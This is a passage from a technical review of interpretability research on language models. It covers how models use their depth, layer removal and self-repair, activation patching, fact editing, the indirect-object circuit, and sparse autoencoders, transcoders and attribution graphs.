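If later layers build on earlier results, a problem with more steps should use more of the network's depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token but had almost no effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly adjust the final probabilities and don't compute results for other layers to use.

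They summarised this in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. It resembles the expected layer that Tenney and colleagues calculated for BERT, which used a different weighting. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in a chain of factual questions. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

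These results conflict with the arithmetic example in Claude Opus 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues found 21, 42 and 49 at increasing depths. Part of the conflict may come from the depth score, which counts effects on later tokens and so would miss a chain of steps that takes place entirely at one token. Csordás and colleagues also examined individual problems with other methods, and still found no sign in Llama that later steps used later layers. But when they trained small models from scratch on mathematics, deeper steps used more layers. Training therefore seems to matter, and the Llama result may not hold for every language model.

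*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained to reason at length, also underuse their depth. It cautioned that the field needs better-validated measures of depth.

Later layers may also contribute little because of the transformer's design. In most current models, each module normalises its input but adds its output to a stream whose magnitude grows with depth. An output of the same size therefore changes the stream proportionally less at layer 70 than at layer 7. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a related explanation, the "Curse of Depth", in which this arrangement makes deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. If so, later layers would contribute little even when a task needs further steps.

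### Models trained to repeat their layers

Some recent models repeat layers by design. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one called Huginn, which runs two ordinary layers, then the same four layers 32 times, then two more ordinary layers. It stores the weights of 8 layers but performs the computation of 132. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, another looped family, has two to three times the usual parameter efficiency.

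Repeating layers did the most harm in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but they never let the model adapt to the change. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes a version of OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary model, that was trained further so that its middle layers could be run repeatedly as a block, with the number of passes varying at random during training. So the failure of repeated layers in Llama 2 reflects how that model was trained, and doesn't show that useful depth requires different weights at every layer.

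In looped models, too, a layer's position does not indicate how abstract its features are. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each pass through the loop goes through stages like those of a whole ordinary model, and that many looped models settle into a fixed cycle. The order of layers inside the loop can still matter. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer badly damaged a model that ran one four-layer block six times, but did much less damage to the other models in the comparison.

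### When later layers make up for the loss

A small effect of removal is hard to interpret even in an ordinary model, because the rest of the network may partly compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Some late MLP blocks that normally lowered the leading token's score also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. With that much compensation, removing a layer that adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3, the same as removing a layer that adds 3 points and has no compensation.

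*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports such self-repair across several model families when single attention heads are removed. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original score. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains in the residual stream. The paper also suggests that self-repair may be linked to iterative refinement, since layers that keep correcting an estimate would also correct some of the error that a removal causes.

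Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components don't react to the removal. For example, an early neuron might add 10 points to a score, and a later one might always subtract 30% of whatever the first adds. Together they contribute 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the first neuron eliminates both contributions, so the score falls by 7, not 10. The later neuron follows the same rule throughout, although the smaller drop makes it look as if something repaired 3 points.

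To test this, they varied the early signal in steps instead of only deleting it, in four models that had to judge statements true or false. If λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed), a later component's contribution E should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, but those two lay between the fitted points, where any smooth curve would have predicted them reasonably well. The alignment between the early neuron's output weights and a later component's input weights also roughly predicted the steepness of that component's line.

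This comes close to a verified mechanism for self-repair, but only on one narrow task. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the rule. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the 7-point fall correctly measures the early neuron's overall contribution, and the 10 points overstate it. If a true backup takes over instead, the fall understates what the removed part normally does. A deletion experiment alone can't distinguish these cases.

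### Strict order, loose stages or gradual refinement

The strict version of the layer-by-layer story fails for residual networks, since they keep working when their middle layers are missing or in the wrong order. Gradual refinement describes the later layers of many of these networks well, but it can't explain everything, because copies of one middle layer can't replace the others in Llama 2, and removing even a few layers hurts performance on arithmetic.

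Loose stages describe these results best. The first and last layers are specialised in almost every model here, and the large middle group tolerates reordering, which broadly agrees with the bands that lenses show in Claude. These experiments don't show that the stages run from simple concepts to abstract ones, because deleting a layer can reveal that it mattered but not what it represented.

Experiments that remove, swap or repeat layers also treat each layer as a unit, and a single layer of Llama 2 7B has about 202 million parameters. A few neurons in one layer could depend on a few in another, and disrupting that dependence might have little effect on a benchmark average. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such links when they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately. For later tokens, the strong effects were confined to a few pairs of layers.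 Some later computations therefore seem to build on earlier results, which can come from many layers back.

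## Patching components and finding circuits

Deleting a layer or an attention head removes everything it contributes, including any information about grammar, topic or the answer to a question. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with that component's activation on a slightly different input, so only the information that differs between the two inputs changes.

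### One pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. To find where a model represents the Colosseum, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean prompt) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record the probability of "Rome".
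3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP block's output at the landmark's last token, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the probability of "Rome" again, and repeat for other components.

The share of the effect restored is:

(p(patched) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

If the probability of "Rome" is 0.90 on the clean prompt, 0.02 on the corrupted one and 0.46 after the patch, the share is 0.44/0.88, or one half.

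The prompts determine what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the prompt's language. A component that does the same thing for both landmarks, such as one that makes the model answer with a place, will score 0 even if the model can't answer without it.

### Sufficient and necessary components

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary, and the result can be the opposite of the first test's.

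Suppose component C is active only when A and B are both active (the "and" case), and that A and B are active on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Restoring A alone does not activate C, because B is still off, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them (the "or" case), restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no effect because B keeps C active. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the "and" case, and redundant backup heads resemble the "or" case.

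An activation that is sufficient to restore an answer may also contain results computed elsewhere in the network. For example, the clean residual stream at layer 20 includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so copying it can restore an answer that layer 5 computed.

### Tracing facts to the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of patching called causal tracing to look for stored facts in GPT-2 XL. They added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt, and then restored clean activations one place at a time.

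Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed a fact by editing a single MLP block. Their method, ROME, adds the product of two vectors to the block's output weights:

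W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b picks out the subject, and a supplies the new answer. After such an edit, the model might place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of edits, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary further training of one layer produced it 99.6% of the time, so ROME's success rate is not strong support for the account.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

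If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and layer, the paper compared the share of the effect that tracing restored with how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to the edits' success. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the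 variation.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict. This also means a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored, because an edit at layer 6 usually works even if tracing locates the fact around layer 18.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They add that this would be surprising, because later layers should need the right input from earlier ones. It is less surprising given how well language models tolerate having their middle layers reordered.

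"Layer L stores fact X" can mean that L's activation carries the fact on this prompt, that L's weights produce it, or that L is the best place to change it. Causal tracing is direct evidence only for the first of these. Even "layer L" is approximate, since researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (five in the main experiments by Hase and colleagues).

### A circuit for choosing a name

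In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour instead of locating one piece of information. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scores the correct name higher in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1 over the other name.

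"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, which changes an attention head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This can show whether one head affects another directly or through a third. The paper found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Where they act | Role |
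|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Produce a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Pass on this signal, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
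| Name movers | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are removed |

The weights support part of this account. When Wang and colleagues applied a name mover's weights directly to the vector for a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

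The circuit also shows later components using the results of particular earlier ones, which most evidence for the layer-by-layer story does not establish. When the researchers patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues first tested faithfulness, or how well the circuit performs on its own. They replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's margin between the two names.

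A faithfulness test can't reveal missing parts, however. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either will pass alone. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking that the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the removed heads were a random set or a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the two margins differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

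This test matters because a circuit can closely match the full model's margin and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of that margin, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Removing components at random was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The last test, minimality, checks that every head contributes something. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing that head changed the margin by at least 1% of the original margin.

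Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted another "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This comes close to verifying the mechanism, because this kind of sentence had not been used to find the circuit. But they predicted only that errors would increase, not by how much, and they concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

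They also report that they don't know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce information about position. They left the MLP blocks intact throughout, although the model can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. Removing all the name movers lowered the margin by only 5% because the backup heads took over, an example of the self-repair that complicates deletion experiments.

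### Patching a direction can create a new pathway

A concept may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a whole head or block, so researchers also patch single directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden values:

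h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network outputs x by computing 2h₂ + h₃, where h₁ and h₃ both equal x and h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal, since the output ignores h₁. Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the x = 5 run even though h₃ hasn't changed. This happens because the patch transfers part of the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to h₂, which does.

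This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, a block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP block to change which name the model prefers. They then removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, which shouldn't change the effect if the model uses that direction to choose the name.

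| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP block: fall in the margin | Residual stream after layer 8: fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the name movers.)

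The residual-stream direction passes this test, but the MLP direction fails it. Patching the whole MLP block even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed even in a block that contains nothing learned in training.

This also helps explain the editing results. A ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing an MLP block's activations along one such direction, so it can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

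### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a genuine representation can include such directions.

They support this with the three-unit network. The direction for h₃ alone is genuine, but the output weights do not respond to part of it. When they removed that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer, but only because they left the remaining direction shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the output weights respond to only one direction in this network. The example is too small to show whether the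 test works.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so one that removes nearly half the margin still matters. Wu and colleagues also criticise a similar experiment on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may force one answer without reflecting how the model recalls facts in general.

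Both groups found the name-position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost none in the MLP block. The dispute is mainly about what a successful patch proves. Researchers who train a direction should at least test it on new examples and compare its effect with that of patching the whole component.

### How much depends on the analyst

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the name circuit's 87% faithfulness score. They got much higher scores when they removed individual connections instead of whole heads, and lower scores when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average. The median score was well over 100% when they removed connections at the circuit's own token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis.

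Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On real sentences, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can look good even when the circuit behaves very differently from the model on many sentences.

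The method of removing the other components can change what the circuit has to do. If researchers set those components to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If they use averages from similar sentences instead, that information is already there, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal is part of the definition of the task.

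Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change the conclusion, with the aim of using circuits as evidence under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement values, the faithfulness measure and the sample of sentences, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations run on GPT-2 small and the name task, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about its size and which layers dominate it.

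Two randomly chosen combinations of choices led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a large circuit mainly in early layers (41.1%), followed by a small one mainly in late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Even when both combinations used the same faithfulness measure, the most influential choice, their claims differed 59.4% of the time.

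These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. About a third of the circuits have 10 connections and over a quarter have 10,000, so a circuit from the first group can overlap with one from the second by at most 0.1%. The name circuit also has important heads in both early and late layers, so asking which layers dominate forces an artificial choice. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the claims, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search methods therefore do better than chance, but by less than one would hope for the most studied circuit in any language model. Mahale has so far tested only one model and one task.

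### Circuits compared across tasks

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested circuit-finding methods on one or two tasks and models, or on small networks with hand-built circuits, according to *MIB* (2025). That paper introduced a broader benchmark, which grades methods by how faithful their circuits are across a range of circuit sizes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes the benchmark's two scores, one for how well circuits preserve task performance and one for how closely they match the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark's four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The shared benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but its scores still depend on how components are removed.

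A faithful circuit may also provide little information about its particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Patching every component separately is slow, so they used two fast approximations, one based on integrated gradients and one on layer-wise relevance propagation.

The gradient method produced consistent circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. Typically, 89% of the components important for one example also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP blocks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

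Circuits made of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing them damaged their own task far more than others, but only about 4% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's shared circuit. So although Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits for narrow tasks, broader tasks may not have them.

The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the gradient method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

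Low consistency could mean a model solves different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods can't detect this, because they average scores over all examples and return a single circuit. For example, if a model adds small numbers from memory and large ones digit by digit, the resulting circuit would mix the two mechanisms and might not describe either one.

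### What a successful patch establishes

Successfully patching a whole component shows that the component carries some difference between two inputs and that the output can depend on that difference. This is causal evidence, but it holds only for the chosen prompts and replacement values.

A patching result doesn't automatically extend to other inputs. The original sentences contained only one "Mary", so the researchers had to test others to find that the S-inhibition heads also attended to a second one. A patch also doesn't rule out other paths, since the backup name movers had little visible role until the researchers removed the main ones.

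Patching also leaves the algorithm open. The label "duplicate-token head" describes what certain heads contribute in these sentences, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether the heads' weights really compare each token with earlier ones. (Whether several algorithms could fit the same interventions is a further problem.)

The name circuit is good evidence that later components use what specific earlier ones have computed, but it is not evidence that representations become more abstract with depth. Heads in the middle layers represent that a name has occurred twice and where, while those near the end copy "Mary".

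## Feature dictionaries and replacement models

The name circuit consists of whole attention heads, but a head or an MLP block usually does many unrelated things across different texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to break models into smaller parts. Neurons were the obvious candidates until researchers came to believe that superposition had mixed several concepts into most of them. Many therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and looked for circuits among its units.

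### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one layer, such as the residual stream at one token, and converts it into a much longer list of feature values a, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x from that list as closely as it can:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over many tokens:

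‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

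The penalty affects which features the dictionary learns. Suppose a model represents "US city" by a direction u and "New York" by a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1, so that its activation for New York is u + v. A dictionary with separate features for u and v needs a value of 1 for each, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing midway between them rebuilds u + v exactly with a value of √2, giving a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "US city" feature stays off for New York. Researchers call this effect "feature absorption". As an example of what it leaves behind, Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

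Early dictionaries also lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the next MLP block uses them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that this is hard to determine because each feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another through the block therefore changes with the rest of the input.

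They proposed the transcoder, which reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, using a wide layer of which only a few units are active at a time. It imitates the block's computation, whereas an autoencoder only rewrites its activations. This makes connections between features easy to calculate. When feature s has the value aₛ, it adds aₛdₛ to the residual stream, where dₛ is its output vector. A later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector eₜ, so the contribution of s to t through the stream is:

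aₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

The dot product is the same on every prompt. If it is 0.5 and feature s has the value 4, then s adds 2 to the total that determines whether t becomes active.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The prediction for block ℓ is:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

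The training loss is the sum of the squared errors of all these predictions plus a penalty for each active feature. The penalty levels off at high activations, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the real MLP outputs. For an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only on prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the original's on half of these prompts can't explain the original without some correction.

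### How to build an attribution graph

The correction applies to one prompt at a time, and the result is a diagram of how features influence each other and the answer:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the factors by which it normalises the stream, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP block's real output, and add the difference back as an "error node".
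3. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.
5. Group the remaining features with related meanings by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the input to each feature a sum of separate contributions. The total input to feature t is Σₛ aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of source s and wₛₜ covers every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each term is one edge.

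After step 2, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would guarantee it even if the transcoder were useless. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

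### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

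The graph contains both a two-step route through Texas and a direct route. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote capitals in general, and these also feed the "Austin" features. In the direct route, the Dallas features have positive edges straight to the "Austin" features.

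Lindsey and colleagues first labeled and grouped the features, then tested those labels and groups on the real model by setting a group's features to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they did this to the Dallas group, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

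For the main test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". In this graph, California features replaced the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and injected the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For some other swaps, all to places that were not US states, they had to inject the new features more strongly to change the answer.

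Like the swap of "spider" for "ant", this is good evidence for a real intermediate step, since the two-step account predicts "Sacramento" before anyone runs the experiment. The test doesn't show how much the direct route matters when nobody intervenes. If Texas normally adds 6 to the score for "Austin" and the direct route adds 2, a strong enough push towards "Sacramento" changes the answer to "Sacramento", and it would also do so if Texas added 2 and the direct route added 6. The swap also doesn't show how the model gets from Dallas to Texas.

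The intervention technique also makes some of the agreement between graph and experiment automatic. It holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the change in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

The researchers report that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This figure is their rough judgement rather than a test score, and they add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

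### Intermediate concepts across layers

Most of the graphs start with features for particular tokens, have more abstract features in the middle, and end with features that promote particular output words. The Jacobian lens readings were also most abstract in the middle layers.

The graphs go further than the lens by showing which features feed which. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several routes at once. One set of features narrows down the approximate size of the answer. Another responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, though almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. The later features get their values from identifiable earlier ones, as the layer-by-layer story requires, but the routes run in parallel, and "ends in 5" is hardly more abstract than "6 plus 9".

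Features for an intermediate concept can also be active at an earlier word than the one they affect. Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". In a related test, suppressing the features for both words and adding "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

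It is hard to tell from a graph how many steps a computation takes, because the number depends on the type of transcoder used. Ameisen and colleagues compared two types on a question about capitals. The average path from input to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement, so it is wrong if the reinforcement really happens in the model.

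The penalty on active features can remove a real step. Suppose feature A always activates B, B always activates C, and B is active only when A is. A cross-layer transcoder can drop B and have A supply B's later contributions directly, which lowers the penalty without making the predictions less accurate. Part of the direct edge from Dallas to Austin might therefore be a product of the transcoder. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the step stayed in the graph despite the penalty and then passed an independent test on the real model.

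### Where the graphs stop working

Frozen attention patterns are the most serious limitation, because a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the words after the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns.

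In another example, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out features that are off, even when their being off is what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a half-familiar name, we have to know why those features were off.

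Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by removing features from the real model and comparing the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. They then made the same small changes in the real model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus less reliable for long chains of links, which the layer-by-layer story describes, than for single links.

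### Names that need no training

People claim that we can name dictionary features, that changing them steers the model, and that the model itself computes with them. The first two claims can be true when the third is false. The merged New York feature has a clear name, and adding it would push a model towards New York, but in that example the model represents "US city" and "New York" separately.

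Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what can be inferred from a feature having a good description. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Another language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then tried to judge from each description alone whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

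In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They did no better than chance in a control that gave every token a new random input vector each time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself may consist of many rare elements, which a random network passes on in a form that an autoencoder can separate. A feature for a single word, such as "serendipitous", can score very well even if the network has learned nothing.

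One of their measurements did separate the trained models from the random ones. They checked whether each feature's strongest activations fell on a single token or on many different ones. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random models. This modestly supports the claim that abstraction rises with depth, and it includes the untrained control that much of the older evidence lacked. However, the test measures the variety of tokens rather than abstraction, so a feature for an arbitrary mixture of words would also score highly.

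Researchers can also misname features in trained models. They can check the names of arithmetic features exactly by measuring each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many mistakes in the names they had chosen from text examples. For instance, they had named the feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5. Features can also be narrower than their names. For example, twelve prompts all led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

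### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary recovered the model's own units, training it again should recover the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders trained with the penalty given above were more consistent between runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

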